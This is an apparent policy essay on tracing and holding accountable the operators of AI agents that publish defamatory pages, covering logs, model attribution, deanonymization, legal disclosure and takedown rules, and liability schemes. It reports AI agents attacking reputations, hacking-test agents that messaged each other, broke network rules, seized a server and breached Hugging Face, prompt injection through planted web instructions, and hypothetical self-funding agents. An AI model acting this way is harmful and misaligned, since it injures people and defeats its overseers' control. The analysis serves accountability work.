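An inference company that keeps its customers' text can do almost everything OpenAI or Anthropic can do to trace an agent. Some companies don't keep it, and an attacker can choose one of those. Suspending an operator's account is also less effective than with a closed model, because the operator can run the same weights through another company that day.

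A provider that rents out computers normally doesn't see what its customers' programs are writing, so it can't search for Ines's name. But it can look up which customer was using a particular network address at a particular time. If the web host's log contains that address, the provider can identify whoever paid for the machine. If the operator runs the agent program at home and only the model on a rented machine, the web host sees the home address instead and has no record of the provider.

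### The traces that remain

Suppose Ines's attacker runs a model on a gaming computer and uploads the page about her from home. The web host has the email address from the sign-up form and the network address of the upload. A court can order the internet provider to match the network address to a subscriber, if the provider still has the record. An operator who takes no precautions may be easier to find when running a model at home than when using a vendor's model, because nobody has to search thousands of customer sessions. If the operator connects through Tor or another anonymising service, the network address won't identify them.

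If a page has its own domain, somebody registered that domain and probably paid for it and for hosting, which leaves further records. Free hosting leaves no payment record.

Activity patterns reveal less about an agent's operator than about a human author, because an agent can post at any hour, regardless of its operator's time zone. The times when an agent suddenly changes behavior might be more useful, because the operator may have been awake then and sending it instructions.

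Writing style can point to the model an agent runs on or to the person who operates it. Articles the agent wrote show the model's habits, and anything the operator wrote, such as the statement on MJ Rathbun's blog or parts of the personality file, shows the operator's.

### Identifying the model and the person

Researchers have recently tested both kinds of identification. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and open models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3. They trained a classifier on the answers' layout, grammar, word choice and meaning. To make the classifier's task harder, they had a language model paraphrase the answers, and they removed the openings, endings, formatting, capitals and punctuation.

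In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues used LLMs to try to identify people online. They took 338 Hacker News users who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, removed names and links, and gave an AI agent a description based on each user's posts. The agent then searched the web for the person. A second test started with a LinkedIn profile and looked for that person's account among about 89,000. A third split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. In the table, precision is the share of guesses that are right.

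| Test | What a correct answer names | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models, original text (Modarres and colleagues) | A model | 81% right, against 12.5% by chance |
| Eight models, paraphrased and stripped text | A model | 56% right |
| Pairs of Llama models, original text | A model | 61% to 72% right, against 50% by chance |
| Hacker News user to real identity (Lermen and colleagues) | A person | 67% right, 7% wrong, 25% no answer |
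| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | A known person's account | 45% found at 99% precision |
| Reddit profile to Reddit profile, films only | Another account of the same person | 3% found at 99% precision |

The classifier always chose one of its eight candidates, so it would have attributed a text from a ninth model to one of them. Accuracy is higher with fewer candidates. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites an earlier study that reached 97.1% among five chat systems. That study still reached 88.9% with the words in random order, so much of the evidence must be in the vocabulary. The paper also cites LLMmap, which can distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight specially written exchanges. Someone could try LLMmap on an agent that answers messages, but not on one that publishes an article and then stops responding.

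An agent's writing may also be less typical of its underlying model than the text in these tests. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that such identification is sensitive to the model's instructions and text-generation settings. MJ Rathbun's personality file included an instruction to have strong opinions, which an ordinary test prompt does not contain.

If the classifier points to a closed model, Ines learns which vendor to contact. If it points to an open one, she can contact the inference companies that serve it, but the operator may have used none of them. The classifier will often be wrong, so she would be unwise to rule out a vendor based on its result.

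#### Matching an operator's own words

Lermen and colleagues' method relies mainly on what people reveal about themselves. One language model extracts details such as jobs, places and interests from a user's posts. Software then finds the profiles with the most similar details, and a more capable model compares the best candidates and gives a confidence level. The method works much better than older ones, which found only 0.1% of the Hacker News accounts at 99% precision.

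An agent's articles contain few such details about its operator. Ines's attacker might reveal an interest in one local family and nothing else. In the film test, at 90% precision, the method matched 3.1% of users who mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more. An operator who had posted under the same account for years before handing it to an agent would be much easier to match than one who opened a new account for the attack.

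The Hacker News users were also unusually easy to identify, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. And every one of them had a real identity online to find. In an investigation, the operator may have no matching profile at all. The precision then depends on how common matches are:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + \pi \cdot \text{FMR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPIR}}$$

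In this formula, π is the share of anonymous accounts that have a match. Among those accounts, TPR is the share that the method matches to the right person, and FMR is the share that it matches to the wrong person. Among accounts with no match, FPIR is the share for which the method still gives a name.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, their method can find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That would require a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of no more than about one in a million (0.0001 × 0.09 ÷ 9). They tested about 5,000 accounts with no match, so they must have seen no errors at that setting. But that result is consistent with a true FPIR as high as six in 10,000. At that rate, only about 1.5% of the names would be right. The estimate may be correct, but the test is far too small to establish it.

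The web search agent costs between $1 and $4 per profile, which Ines could afford, and it needs no court order. She should treat the result as a lead, because one in ten of the names it gave in the Hacker News test was wrong. If she publicly accused the wrong person, she would harm their reputation as the attacking agent harmed hers. The method is safer when she already suspects somebody and other evidence supports the match.

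### How capable the model has to be

MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh took web searches, a few tool calls and fluent English, so an attacker does not need the best available model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.5, an open model released two weeks before the attack on Shambaugh, scored 148 on that index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

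The lag varies with the measure. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, puts the gap on Epoch's index at roughly three to seven months since early 2025, but cautions that such tests use simpler software than the agent programs people use. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months. None of these lags would give much protection. Even if MJ Rathbun had used the best model in the world in February 2026, an equally good open model would have been online by June with a four-month lag, or by October with an eight-month lag.

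The largest open models don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. According to a copy on Longterm Wiki of an August 2025 Epoch page, a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models of up to about 40 billion parameters, and these performed as well as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests. An operator who wants the strongest open model will therefore usually have to use an inference company or rent machines, which leaves an account or payment record. An operator can avoid both by running a smaller model at home.

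Chocron and colleagues point out that even sophisticated criminals choose hosted models. A suspected Chinese state group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on about thirty targets, and one person used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. But these cases are weak evidence about reputational attacks. Breaking into a government network is hard enough that a better model is worth the risk of leaving a log, while a hostile article is easy to write without one. Convenience is a stronger reason to expect careless operators to stay with hosted models.

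#### Will open models write such an attack?

Some open models refuse plainly abusive requests. In *TriEval* (2026), four models, including the open Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, declined every hostile prompt, such as a request for a message telling someone they are worthless. But *HarmProfile* (2026) quotes part of a report that the open model Qwen3.6-35B wrote when asked to defame Elon Musk by claiming that he had poisoned a water supply. This model has 35 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on the gaming card that Epoch described. The paper also includes a hateful message that Grok 4.1, a hosted model, wrote about a named classmate, so hosted models can comply too.

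One example doesn't show how often a model complies, and the rate may depend heavily on how the request is worded. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four closed models to produce fallacious arguments for the same 80 claims. A single model's refusal rate varied by nearly 100 percentage points depending on how the request was framed and the type of fallacy. Whether open models vary as much is unknown. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of open models, cautions that results depend strongly on the choice of test and judge.

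These tests cover only single pieces of text, so they don't establish whether an open model would research a private person over many steps and publish an article about them without an explicit order to attack. Open models are probably able to do this, since Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks for which people pay Anthropic. A malicious operator also doesn't need a model that attacks on its own initiative, because they can ask for an "investigation" of Ines's decisions and supply the false accusation themselves.

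### Checks by computing providers

A computing provider could verify its customers' identities, as banks do when someone opens an account. If the attacker had rented the machine that uploaded the page about Ines, a court could then get a verified name from the provider. The attacker could still pay someone else to sign up, or rent from a provider in a country without such checks.

The main drawback is the number of people a provider would have to check. A rule aimed at companies that train powerful models could exempt small customers, but a rule aimed at these attacks could not, because writing an article takes almost no computing. At 30 tokens a second, a model can write an article as long as the one about Shambaugh in less than a minute. To catch such an attack, the provider would have to check nearly everyone who rents a graphics card for an hour, including students, researchers and film-makers.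 It would then hold identity documents that criminals could steal, and people without accepted documents would lose access. This is a heavy burden to put on honest customers to catch the few who rent machines to attack someone's reputation.

A lighter rule would not require customers to prove their identity, but would require providers to record which customer used which network address and to pass complaints on to that customer. Many providers probably do both already. This would help with careless operators, who might switch the agent off after a complaint.

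Inference companies are a better place for stricter measures because they handle the text. They can scan it for harassment, search it for a canary and add a watermark as they generate it. Requiring them to keep readable logs would cause more problems, since hospitals and law firms may choose an inference company because it does not store their text. Strict rules would also give malicious operators a reason to move to home hardware, which someone who already owns a gaming computer could do at no extra cost. A register of everyone who buys a graphics card would intrude on the privacy of millions of gamers and miss the cards already sold.

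### Conditions on releasing a model

Developers can attach conditions to the weights. Epoch's table lists Google's Gemma 4 31B as open with restrictions on use, and Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted. A licence that forbids harassment lets the developer object when somebody breaks it, but only after someone has found that person. The developer could also require people to register before downloading, but a registered user can pass the file to anyone, and the list of registered users would not show who wrote a particular article.

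Delaying the release of open weights gives society time to prepare for new abilities, such as better hacking. It does little about reputational attacks, because anyone can already download models that write well enough for that.

A watermark in the weights would help tracing most, because Ines could at least use it to learn that a particular open model wrote the page. Watermarking seems to do little harm to a model's ability, since Bakshi and colleagues found no meaningful loss on three standard tests. It does reduce privacy, because the developer could recognise text from honest users too. At the threshold Bakshi and colleagues used for paraphrased text, a platform that checked 100,000 human-written posts would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

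Developers could stop releasing weights altogether, but people who need to keep their data on their own machines, such as a doctor with patient records, would lose access to better models. Ines's attacker could also keep using a model that had already been released.

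## Attacks with no known operator

When nobody takes responsibility for an agent, the target can rarely tell why. The page is posted under a username, and messages to the account get either no reply or a reply from the agent. But the reason determines whether the target can find the person responsible with a polite email, with a court order, or not at all.

### Why nobody answers

| Situation | Documented? | What might lead to a person |
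|---|---|---|
| The operator is hiding | Yes, in the attack on Shambaugh | Court orders, public attention |
| The operator has forgotten the agent | No known attack | A complaint that reaches the person paying the bills |
| The operator does not know what the agent did | Yes, in hacking incidents at OpenAI and AISI | Matching the victim's evidence with the operator's records |
| A third party has redirected the agent | A known security weakness, but no known attack on a reputation | The operator's session history |
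| The agent pays for its own hosting | No | Records of whoever first started it |

MJ Rathbun's operator hid for six days and then came forward anonymously. Nobody has come forward as the operator of HermeneuticMind, a suspected AI agent on Wikipedia.

The operator of a forgotten agent can be hard to reach, because operators often give an agent its own email account, and the agent may be the only one reading it. The company that rents out the server or sells the model calls may be the best one to pass on a complaint, because its bills are more likely to reach a person.

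Chocron and colleagues describe how a third party can redirect an agent by planting an instruction on a web page. The agent reads the page and starts leaking data. A similar instruction could make a stranger's agent publish an accusation. Tracing the agent would then lead to an operator who did nothing wrong, and investigators would have to find the page in the agent's history and trace whoever wrote it. A malicious operator can also use redirection as an excuse, by planting the instruction on their own page and sending the agent to read it.

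An agent that pays its own running costs is still hypothetical. Hadfield and colleagues warn that AIs without a human principal might try to run themselves on poorly monitored computers.

### How Hugging Face found its attacker

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-documented case of an operator who did not know what its agents had done. The victim of this hacking attack was a technology company with far more evidence than a private person would have. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company analysed with its own AI agents. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the attacker did, but it did not know who the attacker was, which model the attacker used, or whether a vendor hosted that model.

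OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity during a test of its models' hacking ability. Staff saw no connection to Hugging Face at first. They then discovered the agents had been storing files in an account at another company, and on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among those files.

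OpenAI's staff told Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack. It also said that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. These matches showed that the companies were probably investigating the same incident.

Chocron and colleagues are right that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI. The traffic did contain a clue, the server name, but such a name may mean little to anyone who doesn't already suspect its owner.

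Some OpenAI staff knew that something was wrong weeks before the company's agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, staff linked another alert to the hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff shut down an internal server after finding that agents had taken it over. OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days later, and the compromise of Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise the significance of the agents' messages. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 12 July whether its agents were responsible, OpenAI might well have denied it in good faith and been wrong.

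Credentials were good evidence because each was a unique string that both companies could look up. The target of a hostile article has less evidence, mainly the text, the account name and the times of posting. Publishing these details, as Shambaugh did, gives an operator who is unaware of the attack a chance to recognise their agent. It also draws attention to the accusation, which Ines may not want.

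### Suing someone without a name

If the operator is hiding, the target may need a court to make companies disclose what they know.

#### The American tests

In the United States, Ines could sue the operator as "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to subpoena the web host for the account holder's name before the case proceeds. The host would normally tell the account holder, who could anonymously ask the court to block the subpoena. The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so many courts examine the claim before allowing the speaker to be identified.

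Two state court decisions set the best-known tests: *Dendrite v. Doe*, from New Jersey in 2001, and *Doe v. Cahill*, from Delaware in 2005.

| Requirement | *Dendrite* | *Cahill* |
|---|---|---|
| Try to notify the anonymous speaker | Yes | Yes |
| Set out the exact statements | Yes | Not as a separate step |
| Produce evidence | Enough to support each element of the claim | Enough to survive summary judgment on each element that the claimant can prove without the speaker's name |
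| Weigh the right to anonymity against the strength of the claim | Yes | No |

At summary judgment, a judge can end a case if the evidence could not support a verdict for one side. The *Cahill* court made an exception for actual malice, because a claimant can hardly prove what an unknown person believed. The same reasoning should apply to an unknown operator's negligence. Some other courts require less, such as a claim made in good faith.

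Both claimants lost. Dendrite, a software company, could not show the messages about it on a Yahoo board had done any harm. Patrick Cahill, a town councillor, failed because the court thought readers would take the posts about him as opinion. Shambaugh would probably have the same problem as Cahill. Ines would do better, because she can swear that she took no bribe and produce the archive's records of why it rejected the entries.

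Agents complicate the notice requirement. Claimants often notify an anonymous speaker by posting a message where the original statement appeared. If an agent runs the account, the agent may read the notice without its operator seeing it. The agent might also file an objection, and it is unclear what a judge should do with an objection that no person wrote.

A contested request to identify an anonymous poster can be slow. The posts about Cahill appeared in September 2004, and the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in October 2005 on whether he could learn who wrote them. An unopposed request should be much quicker, but the model vendors may still delete their logs before a court grants it. If the host or a vendor refuses to preserve its records, Ines's lawyer can seek a court order.

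#### The English disclosure order

In England, Ines could apply for a *Norwich Pharmacal* order. It takes its name from a 1974 case in which the House of Lords made the customs authorities reveal who had imported a chemical in breach of a company's patent. The order can apply to an innocent company that has become mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing. The applicant has to show that:

- somebody has arguably committed a wrong against them
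- they need the information in order to take action
- the company was involved in a way that helped the wrongdoer, and can probably supply the information.

The judge then decides whether disclosure is proportionate. In 2007, the football club Sheffield Wednesday and several of its directors sought the identities of fans who had criticised them on a message board. The judge ordered disclosure for the more serious allegations but refused it for posts that were merely abusive or looked like jokes. Under that approach, the accusation of bribery would justify an order more easily than MJ Rathbun's claim that Shambaugh was insecure.

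The applicant normally pays the company's costs as well as their own, and can try to recover them later from the wrongdoer. If nobody turns out to be behind the account, or the person has no money, the applicant bears the whole cost.

Many hosts and vendors are American. Since October 2022, English rules have allowed claimants to serve these applications on companies abroad, but an American company might not obey an English order. Ines could instead ask a US federal court to order disclosure for use in an English case, but she would then need lawyers in both countries.

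The order might also apply to a model vendor, on the argument that its model wrote the accusation. But a judge might be reluctant to order a search of thousands of customers' records when nobody knows whether that vendor supplied the model.

#### Where the trail ends

One order is rarely enough. If the host can disclose only a network address, Ines will need a second order against the internet provider. Even then, the subscriber may be a family, a café or the owner of a hacked computer rather than the operator. The host and the internet provider may also be in different countries.

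American federal courts normally give a claimant 90 days to deliver the lawsuit to the defendant. Judges can extend this period while the claimant looks for a name, but they eventually dismiss a case against a John Doe whom nobody can find. The deadline for suing, usually one year in England and one to three years in American states, may also pass during the search.

English courts sometimes allow a claim against "persons unknown" if the claimant can bring it to the defendants' attention, for example through an email account they use. In 2019, the UK Supreme Court refused to allow such a claim against a hit-and-run driver because nobody could reach the driver. Ines can send the claim to the agent's account, but an operator who has forgotten the agent is about as hard to reach as that driver. She would need to persuade the judge that a person reads the account's messages.

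### Getting the page taken down

Ines may care more about getting the page removed than about who wrote it. Her chances of getting it removed depend mainly on which country's law applies to the host.

| Law | Effect of a complaint on the host | Effect of not knowing who posted |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (United States) | None in most defamation cases | None |
| Digital Services Act (European Union) | The host must decide on it, and may become liable if it leaves clearly illegal content online | None |
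| Defamation Act 2013, section 5 (England and Wales) | The host must follow a timetable to keep its defence | The host can lose its defence if it ignores the complaint |

#### Immunity in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. In an early case, someone used AOL in 1995 to post advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, but he never found out who had written the advertisements. An appeals court ruled in 1997 that AOL was immune even though it knew about the posts.

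Winning against the author may not help either. Dawn Hassell, a California lawyer, obtained a judgment that a Yelp review was defamatory and an order to remove it, but in 2018 the state's supreme court held that she could not enforce the order against Yelp. Many websites voluntarily remove content after such a judgment, but a judgment is hard to get when the target cannot identify the author.

An agent could in theory create a gap in this immunity. The law defines an information content provider as a "person or entity" at least partly responsible for creating the information. An AI agent is probably neither, so Ines might argue that nobody other than the host provided the page. The host would reply that the unknown operator, or the company that made the model, was at least partly responsible. That reply would probably succeed, because the law does not require anyone to know who the other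 provider is. A host would have a weaker defense if its own AI system had written the page.

#### Notice and action in the European Union

The Digital Services Act requires every hosting service to let people report illegal content electronically. Ines would give the exact address of the page, explain why it is illegal, and include her name, email address and a statement that she is acting in good faith. The host must then decide carefully and without undue delay, and tell her its decision.

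A host is not liable for illegal content that it doesn't know about. It loses this protection if it receives a report that lets it recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination and still fails to act promptly. An accusation of bribery is hard to assess this way, because the host cannot tell from the page whether Ines took any money. She should attach evidence to her report, such as the archive's written reasons for rejecting the entries.

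The agent may repost the accusation in different words. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019, in a case about Facebook, that a national court can order a host to remove statements equivalent to one already found illegal. They must be similar enough for the host to recognise them without judging each one afresh. A model can easily write versions too different to meet that test, or post the accusation on a host the order doesn't cover.

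#### England's rule for unidentified posters

Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives a website a defence if somebody else posted the statement. The claimant can defeat the defence by showing that she lacks enough information to sue the poster, that she sent the website a valid complaint, and that the website did not respond as regulations require.

Under those regulations, the website has 48 hours to forward the complaint to the poster, who then has about five days to reply. A poster who wants the statement to stay online must give the website a name and postal address. If the poster doesn't answer, or the website has no way to contact them, the website must remove the statement within 48 hours to keep the defence. If the poster gives these details but won't let the website share them with the complainant, the statement can stay online, and the complainant would need a court order to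 get the name.

This works well against an operator who has forgotten the agent, because the page comes down if nobody replies. It also works against a hidden operator who won't give an address. But an agent that reads its own email could reply with an invented address. The regulations treat obviously false details as no reply, but a plausible false address would keep the page online, at least until Ines tried to use it.

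The website is not automatically liable if it ignores Ines's complaint. She would still have to prove her case, including serious harm to her reputation. Another section of the Act normally directs claimants to sue the author, editor or publisher first, but it makes an exception when that isn't reasonably practicable, which seems to cover an untraceable operator. A small foreign host with no business in England may still not care whether it has a defence there.

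#### Removal from search results

If the host refuses to act, Ines can try to make the page harder to find. In the EU and the UK, data protection law lets people ask a search engine to remove a result from searches for their name. The page stays online, and other searches can still lead to it.

In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a search engine must remove a result if the person it concerns shows that a significant part of the page is manifestly inaccurate. The person needs only the evidence that they can reasonably be expected to find, and does not have to win a case against the author first. This rule suits a target whose attacker is unknown, though proving that something never happened can be difficult. Ines's best evidence would be a written statement from the archive.

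The United States has no equivalent general right, and Section 230 also protects search engines. The EU right does not normally require a search engine to remove results from versions intended for other parts of the world. But most people who might look up a local archivist probably live near her, so removal in one country could prevent much of the harm.

### Agents with nobody behind them

Takedown rules work whether or not the agent has an operator. Compensation has to come from somebody with money, so an agent that ran by itself would need different rules for compensation.

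An agent with no operator would have to earn money, hold it and pay for computing. Hadfield and colleagues think cryptocurrency would suit it because anyone can open a wallet without proving who they are, and nobody can reverse a payment. They suggest limiting agents' access to ordinary payment systems, freezing accounts linked to rogue agents, and training models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly instructs them to use it. They concede that strict limits on ordinary payments could push agents towards cryptocurrency. The training would also do little to restrain a downloaded model that somebody has retrained.

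Somebody would have installed even this agent, given it a goal and probably paid its first bill. Investigators might find that person through old payment records, though none may be left if the agent has changed servers several times. The company hosting the agent could stop it immediately.

#### A default responsible party

A legislature could make someone responsible for an agent by default unless they identify its operator. Similarly, under English law, a car's registered keeper can become liable for a private parking charge if they don't say who was driving. For agents, the default party could be the owner of the hosting account or, if the owner can't be identified, the company that rented out the server.

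Holding hosting companies liable for these attacks would encourage them to learn who their customers are. It would also make them pay for attacks they did not write and could not have predicted. Many would respond by refusing anonymous customers or deleting anything that provoked a complaint, including accurate criticism. The rule would not cover an agent running on someone's home computer, which has no hosting company, unless it also applied to the website that published the attack.

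A narrower duty would be easier to defend. If a hosting company could not contact its customer within a few days, it would have to suspend the agent, but it would not owe damages. This would extend the English rule for websites to the computers that agents run on. It would not compensate Ines, but it would stop a forgotten agent from writing about her again.

#### Deposits and insurance

Compulsory deposits would provide money without anyone having to find the operator, but each deposit would have to cover the worst harm its agent might do. As an invented example, if one agent in 10,000 caused $20,000 of damage each year, full cover would require a $20,000 deposit for every agent, while an insurance pool would need about $2 per agent per year, plus administration. Deposits large enough to compensate a target would therefore exclude most hobbyists.

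Ordinary liability insurance usually excludes harm that the policyholder intended, so a malicious operator's policy would probably not pay. A hidden operator would not buy a policy at all.

Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, and motor insurers fund it through a levy. A similar fund for the targets of untraced agents, paid for by model vendors and hosting companies, might get round both problems. Careful operators would bear part of the cost through higher prices, as careful drivers do.

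Fraud would be harder to control than it is with road accidents. An accident usually leaves injuries that a doctor can examine, but anyone can have an agent publish a false story about themselves and then claim compensation. The fund could cover the cost of court applications, takedown requests and a published correction, and leave damages for lost reputation to the courts. That would give a fraudster much less to gain and still pay for most of what Ines needs.

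#### Companies run by agents

A more ambitious idea is to give agents a legal entity that owns property and can be sued. Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AI. The owner gives an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the manager can pass limited powers to other AIs. The certificate ties each contract or payment to the company and so to its owners, who could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

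Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to influence how the AIs behave. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, which the company would own. If the company had to pay damages, its AIs would have less to spend on their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid wrongdoing and to share control only with AIs they could rely on. Badly run companies would lose their money and disappear. This argument assumes that agents last long enough, and plan carefully enough, for future resources to affect their behavior, so it would not apply to an agent that someone starts for one attack and then deletes.

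The certificate is also poorly suited to reputational attacks. A bank would demand it before making a loan, because without it the company has not legally agreed to anything. Readers of a hostile article don't demand a certificate, so the A-corp, like an agent ID, would help Ines only if website hosts required it. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough.

##### Delaware

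Delaware, where many American companies register, may test a similar entity. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez announced the plan in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). John Nay runs Norm Ai, which turns laws into instructions for AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create "artificial intelligence companies" within a supervised trial.

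An AI agent would manage each company on behalf of a single member, who is similar to an owner. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that the agent would have to keep a log of its activities. The member would be liable for the company's debts only if they left it with too little capital or used it to break the law or commit fraud.

The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) adds that companies would need minimum capital and would have to tell prospective business partners that they are autonomous. A committee of state officials would decide which companies could join the 30-month trial. The bill awaits the legislative session that starts in January 2027.

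The main objection is that the company would protect its owner. David Hoffman, a law professor, warned of "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, fears that powerful AI companies and their investors could use the entity to escape responsibility for reckless conduct. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define who is liable. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* also points out a conflict of interest, because one of the plan's two promoters would run the scheme and the other founded the company building it.

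The objection about liability is persuasive from a target's point of view. Suppose Ines wins $50,000 against an operator whose agent belongs to a company with $10,000. If that counted as adequate capital and the operator did not intentionally break the law, she would collect only the $10,000. Without the company, she could pursue the operator's own savings. The company's member can also be another company, so the records may not lead her directly to a human. The duty to disclose covers business partners but not the people the agent writes about. The log could help her prove what happened, but only once she knew which company to sue.

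##### Argentina

Argentina's government sent its congress a broader company bill on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Article 14, which MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes, defines an "automated company" as one that uses AI agents or autonomous software to do its ordinary work without employees. The company would be liable with its own assets for harm those systems cause. It would also have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name, according to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*.

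CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* explains that, under Argentina's bill, a human administrator would have to oversee an AI-run company. The bill also covers organisations run through a blockchain. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that these would need a human representative, as well as a promoter with unlimited liability for the organisation's obligations when it is formed.

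President Javier Milei defends the idea in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argues that if AI-run companies are riskier than others, it becomes more important to identify assets that an injured person can claim. He was replying to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who objects that nobody can imprison an AI and that the plan removes a clearly accountable human. Milei answers that if an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, as Harari expects, it should be cautious.

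Milei is right that some assets are better than none, but he compares a company that has money with an agent that has neither money nor an operator. A person who wants to stay hidden won't register a company. An agent trying hard to avoid bankruptcy might also hide its wrongdoing instead of refraining from it. Hadfield and colleagues note that existing law can already hold people and companies responsible for agents without making the agents legal persons.

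The Argentine government has since made a concession on human responsibility. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, announced in August 2026 that the bill would require a responsible natural or legal person. Under that wording, the responsible person could be another company, whereas El Cronista describes the change as requiring identifiable humans. The wording was still under negotiation in late August. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, combines provisions for automated companies with rules on identifying their real owners.

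CNA also quotes Arbel's suggestion that the bill should give agents a digital ID for their dealings with people and companies. This would help Ines more than the company itself, because she can't get compensation from a company's assets unless she can connect the page to the company.

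## Whether being identifiable deters, and what it costs anonymous speakers

An operator who expects to be identified may decide not to attack anyone, so tracing could prevent attacks as well as help targets afterwards. A malicious operator who weighs the risks will hold back if

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times s \times L > G$$

where *p*₁ is the chance that investigators link the agent to an account, *p*₂ is the chance that they link the account to a person, *s* is the chance that the person then suffers a sanction, *L* is what the sanction costs them, and *G* is what the attack is worth to them.

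Nobody knows the real values, so the figures in this example are invented. Investigators link half of attacking agents to an account and half of those accounts to a person. One in five of the people they identify receives a sanction that costs $20,000. The expected cost of an attack is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $20,000, or $1,000. Someone who would pay more than $1,000 for revenge on Ines will go ahead with the attack, even though the sanction is 20 times the expected cost.

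### Which link to improve

The table shows how the expected cost changes when one figure changes. The last column assumes that anyone investigators identify also loses $10,000 whether or not a court acts, for example because clients leave.

| Change | Sanction only | With a $10,000 informal loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $3,500 |
| One tracing link rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | $1,200 | $4,200 |
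| Chance of a sanction rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| Sanction rises from $20,000 to $30,000 | $1,500 | $4,000 |

If the sanction is the only loss, an extra ten percentage points deter most when added to the lowest probability, which here is the chance of a sanction. A legislature would then do better to make lawsuits cheaper than to pay for better tracing. Once the informal loss exceeds $6,000, better tracing deters more.

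Research on ordinary crime suggests that the informal consequences of being caught help to deter people. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. One explanation he offers is that an arrest can damage someone's standing with friends, family and employers, whatever sentence follows. He singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. Two found no convincing evidence that young people offended less once they were old enough to face harsher adult courts. A third found that longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. The fourth found that California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more in prison for a third serious offence, reduced arrests by about 20% among people with two strikes. The fifth, a randomised trial, found that the imminent threat of even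 a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. Nagin adds that certainty deters only if the consequence is unpleasant enough.

NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the research agency of the US Department of Justice, goes further and reports no evidence that raising the likelihood of conviction or imprisonment increases deterrence. If the same were true of reputational attacks, raising the chance of a sanction would achieve much less than the table suggests. But an arrest is frightening and often public, while an operator whose web host has disclosed a throwaway email address has lost almost nothing. Being caught harms that operator only when somebody learns their name or closes their accounts.

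Deterrence also depends on what people believe about the risk. According to NIJ, criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, and police deter them partly by being visible. Vendors that search their logs in secret may catch some operators without deterring others, unless they publish what they did.

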